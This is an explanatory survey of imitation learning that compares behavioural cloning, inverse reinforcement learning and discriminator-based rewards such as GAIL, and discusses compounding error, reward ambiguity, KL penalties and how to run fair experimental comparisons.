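# Comparing Ways of Turning Demonstrations into Reward Signals

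## What it means to get a reward from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of that task done well, called demonstrations. A demonstration can be the sequence of movements a person made while steering a robot arm, or a question paired with a good written answer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list uses that run from self-driving cars in the 1980s through helicopter flight to game-playing and text generation. The motive is much the same in all of them, since it is often easy to show good behaviour when it is hard to write a formula that scores it.

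Designers can train a system to copy demonstrations directly, or they can first turn the demonstrations into a reward, a number that scores behaviour, and then train the system to maximise it. The second approach needs a justification because it takes more computation and has more parts that can fail, yet starts from the same demonstrations.

### Policies, rewards and cloning

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions. In state s, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a. For a walking robot, the state might include the position and speed of every joint, and the action might be the force each motor applies. The action moves the robot into a new state, the policy chooses another action, and this repeats for T steps, where T is called the horizon. The environment's dynamics are the rules for how one state leads to the next.

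A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The dynamics are trivial because the chosen token is added to the end of the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state. The worth of a policy is the total it collects on average:

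J(π) = average over runs of [ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Many authors also multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning methods raise J by trial and error. The policy acts, the reward function scores what happened, and training makes the actions that led to high totals more probable. Imitation experiments usually also have a true reward, which the experimenter hides from the method during training and uses afterwards to judge the result.

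Behavioural cloning needs no reward. It uses supervised learning to train a policy, called the clone, to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the usual loss for a finite set of actions, which is −log π(a | s) averaged over the recorded state-action pairs. If the policy gives a recorded action probability 0.5, that pair adds 0.69 to the sum, and at probability 0.9 it adds only 0.11. For continuous actions such as motor forces, a common choice is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. In language model training, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the −log π loss is applied to the tokens of the demonstrated answer.

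### Why errors compound

The clone learns only from states the demonstrator visited, but at run time its own actions determine which states come next. One mistake can take a car a little nearer the kerb than the human driver ever went. The clone has no examples from there, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the classic quadratic bound from earlier work. If a clone departs from the demonstrator with probability ε on the demonstrator's own states, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the clone's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. This is because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε, and a first mistake can spoil up to T remaining steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected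 number of mistakes per run on the demonstrator's states is 0.1, but the bound allows an excess loss of 10. With T = 1,000 and the same ε, it allows an excess loss of 1,000, equivalent to the maximum loss at every step. Some problems do reach the bound. As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which runs the learner, asks the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reached, adds those labels to the data and retrains, so it requires a demonstrator who is still available.

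Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can avoid any penalty for length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range, the difficulty of the supervised problem does not grow with the horizon, and the class of policies contains the demonstrator's. In their experiments, clones of a simulated walker and an Atari player fell no further behind the demonstrator as the runs got longer. However, they proved that when the demonstrator acts partly at random and the total reward can grow with the horizon, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the guarantee also assumes training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can promise for a neural network. The reviewers knew of no study of how falling short of that minimum affects performance.

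Compounding error can be worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the system and the demonstrator are both smooth and stable, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the horizon. Policies that commit to several actions at once or draw actions from a richer distribution can avoid this growth, as can cloning on sufficiently varied demonstrations. Apart from these exceptions, the theorem covers every algorithm that learns from the recordings alone, including those that infer a reward. Turning demonstrations into a reward therefore does not by itself prevent compounding error, but letting the learner act in the environment and scoring what it does there can help.

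### What a reward adds to copying

A reward function can score the learner's own attempts in the states the learner reaches, whereas the loss in behavioural cloning applies only to demonstrated actions. For example, a reward function can give a robot that has drifted towards the kerb a low score for staying there and a higher one for steering back, even if no demonstration showed that manoeuvre. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models. It describes SFT as off-policy because it trains on text that somebody else wrote, and reinforcement learning as on-policy because it samples answers from the current model and trains on their scores.

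Demonstrations don't guarantee that a learned reward will be right about behaviour the demonstrator never showed, yet a reward network returns a number for any input. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) tested their network by adding random noise to expert trajectories in a simulated hand task. Without a correction, it scored the noisy trajectories almost as highly as the clean ones. When they trained it to give lower values to perturbed copies of the demonstrations, its scores fell steeply as the noise increased. They warn that this correction works only near the demonstrations, so behaviour further from them can still score highly.

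Designers can also reuse a reward to train a larger policy, or to train the same robot on a different floor. They can't reuse a clone this way, because it records what to do but not the purpose of the action.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe that, in information-theoretic terms, passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from one's own policy creates none. Yet training with a reward model often works better in practice than training the policy directly on the data. They examined several explanations, mainly for rewards learned from human preferences, and found most support for the idea that on some problems a good answer is much easier to recognise than to produce. The reward is then a simpler function than the policy, so it can be learned more accurately from a limited dataset, and reinforcement learning only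 has to search among policies that score well under it. If this explanation is correct, a learned reward should help most where answers are easy to check, and there is little reason to expect a gain where judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Even unlimited demonstrations from a perfect demonstrator do not determine the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, including the demonstrator's, so it fits any demonstrations. Ng and Russell had already named this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper in which they formalised the task of inferring a reward from behaviour.

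One could rule out the zero reward by decree. A subtler ambiguity would remain. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 in states where a run ends. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. For example, suppose a robot must pass through a doorway to reach a charger, and R₁ gives it 1 on arrival and nothing before. If γ = 1 and Φ is 0 at the start, 0.7 in the doorway and 0 at the charger, R₂ gives the robot 0.7 for reaching the doorway and 0.3 for reaching the charger, which also adds up to 1. If the robot turns back at the doorway, it loses the 0.7. In general, the added terms cancel and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence, so R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*,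 a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, proved this and also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such ambiguity does harm only if the candidate rewards lead to different results in the intended use. A shaped reward is as good as the unshaped one for training a policy in the original environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) showed that this equivalence can break when the reward is reused in an environment with different dynamics. For example, a learned reward may be high for stepping left because that used to lead to the doorway, and it will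 stay high after someone has moved the door. Demonstrations from several environments narrow the choice of rewards, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found for one standard setting in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

Inferring a reward from human behaviour also requires an assumption about how the two are connected, typically that people choose well but make some random errors. If the assumption is wrong, more data of the same kind will not correct it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) regard every such model as somewhat wrong for humans and ask how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

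### Four families of reward

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and methods differ in how they choose among them. A discriminator-based method trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour, then rewards the learner for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. A likelihood-based method rewards actions that are probable under a policy cloned from the demonstrations, often relative to a reference policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A ranking-based method uses examples of behaviour ranked by quality to learn a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked examples.

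These categories overlap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a standard form of IRL has the same underlying objective as generative adversarial imitation learning, the best-known discriminator method.

### Entropy and KL penalties

Most of these methods do not maximise the reward alone. Left to itself, reinforcement learning pushes all probability onto the highest-scoring action, even if its lead is tiny and due to noise in the reward. An entropy bonus counteracts this. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

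H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

summed over the actions. It measures how spread out the choices are: 0.69 for a fair coin, 0.33 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, 0 for a certainty. The learner then maximises reward plus β times entropy, where β sets the exchange rate. For a single decision, with y standing for the answer chosen, the best policy has an exact form:

π(y) is proportional to exp( r(y) / β )

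With two answers whose rewards are 1 and 0, the better one has a probability of 73% when β = 1 and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1. The size of the reward also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β. With the bonus, the uniformly random policy is the only optimal one under an all-zero reward, so that reward no longer explains every set of demonstrations. The bonus doesn't remove the ambiguity due to shaping, which still leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

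A KL penalty pulls the learner towards a particular policy instead of towards randomness. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the learner π from a reference policy π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

It is zero when the two agree and grows as the learner favours answers that the reference rarely gives. Language-model training commonly subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, with the model as it stood before reinforcement learning for a reference. One reason is that a learned reward is least trustworthy on text unlike anything in its training data. The best policy becomes

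π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

If the reference gives the better of the two answers above only 10% of the time, then β = 1 raises that to 23%, far short of 73%. The penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus an extra term, β log π_ref(y), in the reward. Levine (2018) observes more generally in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that a preference for some actions over others can always be moved into the reward function. Two experiments with the same learned reward but different penalties therefore optimise different objectives.

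Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that IRL with an entropy bonus is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits the policy by maximum likelihood, if the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the candidate policies, scaled by β. Any advantage over behavioural cloning therefore has to come from a narrower set of candidate rewards or from how training goes in practice.

### An example with three answers

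In a small example, we can compute each reward by hand. A language model receives one prompt that has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The table gives the probability of each answer under the demonstrator, the learner at its current stage of training, and a reference model not trained on the demonstrations.

| Answer | Demonstrator | Learner at present | Reference model | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
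| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | second |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | best |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | worst |

The whole answer counts as a single action, after which the run ends, so there are no later states to drift into and shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards. The demonstrator is good but imperfect. It avoids C, yet gives A twice as often as the better answer B. The experimenter knows how the answers rank by true quality, but a method that uses only demonstrations has no access to that ranking.

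## What has to be equal for a comparison to be fair

To learn which reward works best, an experimenter should change the reward and keep everything else the same. Published comparisons seldom manage that. Each method tends to come with its own data, training algorithm and settings, and any one of these can decide the winner. An experimenter should equalise the following, or at least report how they differ:

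- the information each method receives, including rankings, access to the environment and scores from a judge
- the number and source of the demonstrations, and whether they are whole or thinned out
- the optimiser, meaning the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the learner on the reward
- the policy from which training starts
- the number of settings each method may try, and the criterion for choosing among them
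- the treatment of episode endings
- the final measure of success

### Information

In the example with three answers, a method that receives both the demonstrations and a ranking with B above A will probably outperform cloning, but mostly because of the ranking. To separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the method, an experimenter could give cloning the same ranking, for instance by cloning only the top-ranked answers.

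Access to the environment also has to be equal, though this is easier to overlook. Cloning learns only from recordings, whereas generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs to practice in the environment. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can learn most of the standard simulated movement tasks from as few as 200 recorded state-action pairs, but may need 25 million steps in the simulator. If cloning gets the same 200 pairs, both methods have the same demonstrations, but GAIL still has far more experience in the environment.

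Methods like GAIL can lose their advantage over cloning when the learner can't practice. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that try to match how often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair. It proved that the clone is the only optimal solution for one version of this goal, in a finite problem with a single recorded run and no further interaction. When GAIL beats cloning, the result therefore reflects the reward and the practice together, which can still be useful to know where practice is easy to get.

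Judge scores are a third kind of extra information. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trains a discriminator on eight features of each answer, two of which are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. SFT doesn't use those scores, so the paper includes a control that rewards the learner directly with their average and learns nothing from demonstrations. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and a judge compared their answers with that model's. Excluding ties, the control won 72.4% of comparisons and the discriminator method, PARED, won 72.1%, so the judge scores alone could account for the whole gain. When both started from a clone instead, PARED won 85.8% and the control 73.8%, which suggests that the demonstrations helped. But on a second model, Gemma 3-4B, the control did better when both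 started from the clone, winning 75.9% to PARED's 61.8%.

### Demonstrations

The number of demonstrations can change which method does better. Wiliński and colleagues found that with 4,000 demonstrations, SFT scored 79.0% and PARED started from the chat model scored 72.1%. With 500, PARED led by 64.6% to 57.9%, although the confidence intervals just overlap. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) found a similar pattern in simulated control, where cloning usually failed to match the demonstrator from one recorded run but succeeded from ten. The paper introduced ValueDICE, a method that matches the demonstrator's state-action frequencies using stored data.

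The demonstrator matters too. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on demonstrations from several reinforcement learning algorithms. ValueDICE learned efficiently from TRPO's demonstrations, but with DDPG's it stalled after 50,000 steps of progress and never reached the demonstrator's level. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that the best discriminator reward for human demonstrations differed from the best one for demonstrations made by reinforcement learning.

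Many experiments also subsample the demonstrations, meaning they keep only some of the data from each run. Following the original GAIL experiments, Kostrikov and colleagues kept every 20th state-action pair, so a run of 1,000 steps leaves 50 pairs and four runs leave 200. They wrote that they did this to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full runs.

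Li and colleagues explain why thinning hurts cloning in particular. The standard movement simulators are almost deterministic and start every run from nearly the same position, so a clone that has learned one whole run can repeat it without straying far from its data. Thinning removes 19 of every 20 states along that path, leaving the clone without examples of what to do in between. A discriminator method can learn what to do there by practising in the simulator, so thinning makes little difference to it.

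Keeping every 20th pair limits a method differently from keeping fewer whole runs. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that thinned data tend to cover more of the possible states. Twenty thinned runs contain 1,000 pairs, the same as one whole run, but they come from twenty separate attempts, so they are more varied and lack the unbroken path that a clone could follow. Li and colleagues' clone nearly matched the demonstrator when trained on one whole run, whereas clones had done badly in the earlier experiments with thinned runs. Some of that difference may be due to quantity, since four thinned runs contain a fifth as many pairs as one whole run.

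Thinning can also change how methods other than cloning rank. With one complete run, ValueDICE needed less practice than Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). When Li and colleagues gave both methods ten thinned runs, ValueDICE failed but DAC still worked.

### The optimiser and the starting policy

DAC differs from GAIL in how it treats episode endings and in its optimiser, which is off-policy and so reuses old experience. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that DAC cut the practice needed by a factor of ten on average. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) called the comparison unfair because the rival methods were on-policy. Their on-policy version of DAC learned more slowly than GAIL on small grid puzzles. The optimiser can greatly affect how much practice is needed, even when the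 reward stays the same. In one of Kostrikov and colleagues' examples, replacing GAIL's usual optimiser with PPO, which is also on-policy, reduced the practice from 25 million steps to about 10 million.

Giving every method the same optimiser is a sensible remedy, but it can put some methods at a new disadvantage. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had successfully trained three methods with the on-policy algorithms they were designed for, but could not get them to work with a shared off-policy algorithm. A method that fails with a shared optimiser should also be tested with its original one. For language models, every method should also use the same β and reference policy in the KL penalty.

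The starting policy can also reverse a ranking. Wiliński and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They used the demonstration as the better answer and one of the model's own answers as the worse. Starting from the chat model, DPO won 46.9% of comparisons, while the control that optimised judge scores won 72.4%. Starting from the clone, DPO won 82.0% and the control 73.8%.

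The clone won 79.0% before this further training, so training on judge scores made it worse. Comparing the result only with the original chat model would have made it look like a success. When a reward method starts from a clone, the clone's score is the relevant baseline.

### Tuning

Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that an experimenter chooses before training. Trying more settings for one method than for another gives it an unfair advantage, because the experimenter is more likely to find a good one. Suppose one random setting in ten works well for each of two methods. If the experimenter tries five settings for the first method and thirty for the second, the chance of finding at least one that works well is 41% for the first and 96% for the second. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) deals with this by estimating how well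 each method would do, on average, if the experimenter kept the best of a fixed number of random settings.

Baselines often get the least tuning. For example, ValueDICE outperformed cloning when learning from one recorded run. Li and colleagues noticed that the clone did well early in training and then got worse, a sign that it was overfitting, or memorising details of its small dataset. ValueDICE already included a technique against overfitting and did poorly without it. When they gave the clone weight decay, a standard technique against overfitting that penalises large network parameters, it performed about as well as ValueDICE.

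Giving each method the same number of attempts doesn't settle how to pick the best one. Researchers usually pick the setting with the highest true reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) object that someone who had the true reward could train on it directly and would not need imitation. Real users have to choose some other way, so a method that does well only when tuned on the true reward may work poorly for them.

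Hussenot and colleagues tested alternatives on nine simulated tasks, five involving robot locomotion and four involving a robotic hand handling objects. They compared cloning, a discriminator method close to DAC, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which rewards the learner for keeping its state-action pairs close to the demonstrator's. They did not thin the demonstrations, because they saw little practical reason to. For each method and task they trained 500 agents, one for each combination of 100 random settings and five random seeds. They then simulated a user who can try only 25 settings by drawing 25 of the 100, choosing one without using the true reward, and checking how much true reward it earned. They repeated the draw 100 times.

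| Criterion for choosing settings | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | measures how far the states the learner visits are from the demonstrator's | best for all three methods |
| Action error | compares the learner's actions with the demonstrator's in the recorded states | worse, but at least 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases |
| Random network distillation | uses a network's prediction error to detect states unlike the demonstrations | good on movement, weaker on the hand tasks |
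| Learned reward | adds up the reward the method itself produced | usually worse than action error |
| Transfer | reuses settings that worked on other tasks | better with more tasks, but still behind state divergence |

When Hussenot and colleagues used state divergence to choose both the method and its settings, the results were close to the demonstrator's score on both groups of tasks. However, the measure needs a sensible distance between states. Joint positions and speeds provide one, but images would first have to be converted into suitable numbers. The learned reward did badly for the discriminator method, probably because the discriminator changes during training, so totals of 500 in one run and 600 in another are on different scales.

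The selection criterion can also favour one of the methods being compared. Cloning minimises action error, and when Hussenot and colleagues used action error to choose among methods, the chosen methods did about as well as cloning, even on tasks where another method was better. Choosing settings by the true reward let all three methods match the demonstrator on almost every task, and sometimes beat it, which they regard as an artefact of the selection. On the hand tasks, all three did much worse with settings chosen by substitutes for the true reward.

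The practice continues despite their advice. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each setting ten times during training and kept the highest average true reward. Taking the highest of ten noisy results favours methods whose scores fluctuate most. *SynIL* (2026) tuned one setting of a learned reward by hand to get the highest correlation with the true reward.

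### Episode endings

In many tasks, an episode can end early because the robot has fallen over or reached its goal. Standard implementations give the learner zero reward after that point. The learner therefore gains from ending early if the reward it would otherwise have collected is negative, and loses if that reward is positive.

Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from a demonstration. One common reward is −ln(1 − D), which is always positive. Suppose the demonstrator reaches a block in 100 steps and the episode then ends. A learner that the discriminator cannot tell from the demonstrator has D = 0.5 and earns 0.693 per step, or 69 in total. A bad imitator with D = 0.1 earns only 0.105 per step, but if it wanders for 1,000 steps it earns 105 in total, so avoiding the block earns more reward than reaching it.

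Discounting later rewards doesn't necessarily keep a learner from looping short of the goal. Jena and colleagues considered an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the demonstrator's action and zero for any other. They showed that when the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, a learner collects more discounted reward by looping just short of the goal than by finishing. Experimenters usually set γ close to 1.

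The other common reward, ln D, is always negative. At D = 0.4 it is −0.916 per step, so a fairly good imitator that walks for 1,000 steps receives a total of −916. A learner that falls over after 10 steps with D = 0.1 receives only −23. The learner can therefore get a higher total by ending the episode early, which helps if the task is to finish quickly but does harm if the task is to stay upright.

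Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which made the reward, −ln(1 − D), a constant 0.693 per step, and trained a learner on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The learner reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat behavioural cloning, although its reward contained no information from any demonstration. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, a learner using the same formula with a properly trained discriminator failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

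Their remedy is to add an absorbing state, an artificial state that follows the end of every episode and leads only to itself. Demonstrations and the learner's own runs both get one, with a marker that lets the discriminator recognise it. The discriminator then scores this state like any other, and the value of the last real step becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)

The second term is the discounted sum of the absorbing state's reward over all later steps. In the robot arm example, every demonstration ends at the block but a wandering learner rarely ends its episode, so the discriminator may give the absorbing state D = 0.8. With γ = 0.99 and the reward −ln(1 − D), finishing then adds about 159, while wandering forever at D = 0.1 yields 10.5. Once the learner finishes as often as the demonstrator, D falls towards 0.5, but finishing still adds about 69.

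Absorbing states can also correct the bias towards falling over. Suppose the reward is ln D and the demonstrator rarely falls, so D = 0.05 in the absorbing state. Ending the episode then gives a return of about −297, whereas carrying on indefinitely at D = 0.4 gives −92. Kostrikov and colleagues had the learner estimate these sums from experience, because using the formula directly made training much less stable. Orsini and colleagues later found that the lead of −ln(1 − D) on tasks with episodes of varying length disappeared once they added absorbing states.

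Jena and colleagues tested the rewards on five grid puzzles. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only when the learner reaches the goal. In the other three, an episode can also end in failure, for instance when the learner opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
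| −ln(1 − D), learned | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −ln 0.5, constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ln D, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ln 0.5, constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC, with absorbing states | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D), learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The constant reward ln 0.5 beat the learned reward −ln(1 − D) on four of the five puzzles, and both scored zero on the other. The constant reward gives the learner −0.693 per step whatever it does, so the learner tries to end the episode, which on the empty grid means reaching the goal. The constant reward never beat the learned reward ln D, which shows that the discriminator was helping in that case.

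Absorbing states did worst on GoToDoor, where opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts. All endings lead to the same artificial state, so a large reward there can make the wrong door almost as attractive as the right one. The reward in the last row can be positive or negative, and did best or tied for best on every puzzle. It is still biased, though. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, which makes this reward mostly negative and encourages early endings.

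*DERAIL* (2020) offers a simple check using two tiny tasks that differ only in their true reward, which is +1 per step in the first and −1 in the second. A method biased towards ending episodes early scores badly on the first and well on the second. An experimenter who ran only the second task could mistake the bias for successful imitation.

Text generation has a similar problem. The log-probability of a token is never positive, so a reward that sums log-probabilities normally falls as an answer grows. If every token has probability 0.5, an answer of 20 tokens scores −13.9 and one of 200 tokens scores −138.6. A learner can raise its reward by writing a shorter answer, even if the longer one is better.

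### The final measure

A test can favour a method that was trained on the quantity the test measures. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares SFT with DPO on the same model, data and training budget. The test measures how often the model gives the preferred of two answers a higher log-probability. DPO scored 72.7% against 60.3% for SFT on one legal test set, and 91.7% against 58.3% on another. But DPO directly trains the gap between the two log-probabilities, whereas SFT only raises the probability of the preferred answer. The paper attributes DPO's lead to this match between training and test. The result is relevant to choosing a model to score answers, but it doesn't establish which model writes better answers.

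The timing of the measurement also matters. Orsini and colleagues averaged each learner's score over the whole of training, which favours methods that learn quickly over slower ones that end up equally good. The final score is more relevant to a user who will train once and then deploy the policy, provided the experimenter fixed the stopping point without looking at the true reward.

When a language model judges the final results, a method trained on similar judgements may have an advantage. Wiliński and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to produce the scores for training and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the results. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted disagreements as ties. They still caution that part of the gain may come from a style or length that the judge prefers. Human ratings of a sample of the answers would help show how much.

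## Rewards from a discriminator

The best-known discriminator method is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They adapted the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns to produce pictures that a classifier can't tell from real ones.

### The training loop

GAIL needs a set of demonstrations, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is a neural network, and D is again its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from a demonstration. Training repeats four steps:

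1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Update the discriminator so that D rises on demonstrated pairs and falls on the learner's. The usual loss is the average of −ln D over demonstrated pairs plus the average of −ln(1 − D) over the learner's pairs.
3. Convert D into a reward for each of the learner's pairs.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise its total reward.

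Ho and Ermon took one gradient step on the discriminator in each round. They updated the policy with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The demonstrations influence the policy only through the reward.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks against cloning and two older methods that matched averages of hand-chosen features. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance with almost every number of demonstrations tested. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every number, whereas cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. However, these comparisons used only some of the steps from each recorded run, which hurts cloning most. GAIL needed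 about as much practice in the simulator as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators on the true reward.

### From D to a reward

If the discriminator is as accurate as possible and sees equal amounts of both kinds of data, then

D = E / (E + L)

where E is how often the demonstrator produces a given state-action pair and L is how often the learner does. In the example with three answers, the demonstrator gives A with probability 0.6 and the learner with probability 0.2, so D is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The table shows the three common ways of converting D into a reward, and a fourth that Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) proposed in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. In the last row, h stands for ln D − ln(1 − D), which is called the logit.

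| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Learner's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| −ln(1 − D) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| ln D | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.79 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| −h · exp(h) | −3.30 | 0 | 0.32 |

The three common conversions all rank A above B and B above C, although B is the best answer. The rewards depend on how often the demonstrator gives each answer relative to the learner, so quality affects them only through the demonstrator's choices. If the learner did better than the demonstrator by giving B 60% of the time, D for B would fall to 0.33 and the logit reward to −0.69.

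GAIL used −ln(1 − D), though Ho and Ermon let D stand for the opposite probability, so their formula looks different. They proved that, apart from an optional entropy bonus, their method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the demonstrator's state-action frequencies and the learner's. This divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is the same whichever distribution comes first, and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

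The logit reward comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which is also designed to separate the reward from shaping. With the best possible discriminator, the logit equals ln(E / L). Its average over the learner's answers in the example is 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1.61) = −0.585, which is minus the KL divergence of the learner from the demonstrator (the reverse KL). Maximising the logit reward therefore minimises the reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived this result assuming that all episodes have the same length. *f-IRL* (2020) adds that the result holds for an ordinary discriminator but not for the specially structured one in the original AIRL.

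The two rewards differ most on behaviour the demonstrator almost never showed. At D = 0.001, −ln(1 − D) is about 0.001, but the logit is about −6.9. As D approaches zero, the logit falls without limit. At D = 0.999, both rewards are about 6.9.

FAIRL, the conversion in the last row, targets the forward KL, the divergence of the demonstrator from the learner. In the example, it rewards the learner for C, the worst answer, which the learner already gives too often. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making the learner spread out first and move closer to the demonstrator's usual behaviour later.

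FAIRL nevertheless worked about as well as the logit reward in Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests on four simulated movement tasks. With four thinned demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the logit reward led to a score of 8,043, FAIRL to 7,924 and cloning to −62. Cloning also minimises a forward KL, but only over actions in the demonstrator's own states. The researchers concluded that discriminator methods beat cloning because they also match the states the demonstrator visits, not because of the direction of the divergence.

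### What remains when the learner succeeds

Suppose training works, and the learner now gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. D is then 0.5 for every answer, so all three earn the same reward, which is 0.69 under −ln(1 − D), −0.69 under ln D and 0 under the logit. A new policy trained on this final reward with an entropy bonus would give the three answers with equal probability.

A perfectly trained discriminator therefore ends up with no information about the task. In practice the policy never matches the demonstrations exactly, so the last discriminator keeps some information about the task. But nothing in the training loop is meant to preserve that information, so the useful output of GAIL is the policy.

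### Half a million agents

The basic loop leaves many choices open. Orsini and colleagues built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including how D's output is converted into a reward, four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator. They used it to train over 500,000 agents.

The experiments used ten tasks. Five involved simulated robots that walk, run or hop, with demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent. The other five involved a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent and one from a human operator. Each task had 11 recorded runs, from which only every 20th state-action pair was kept.

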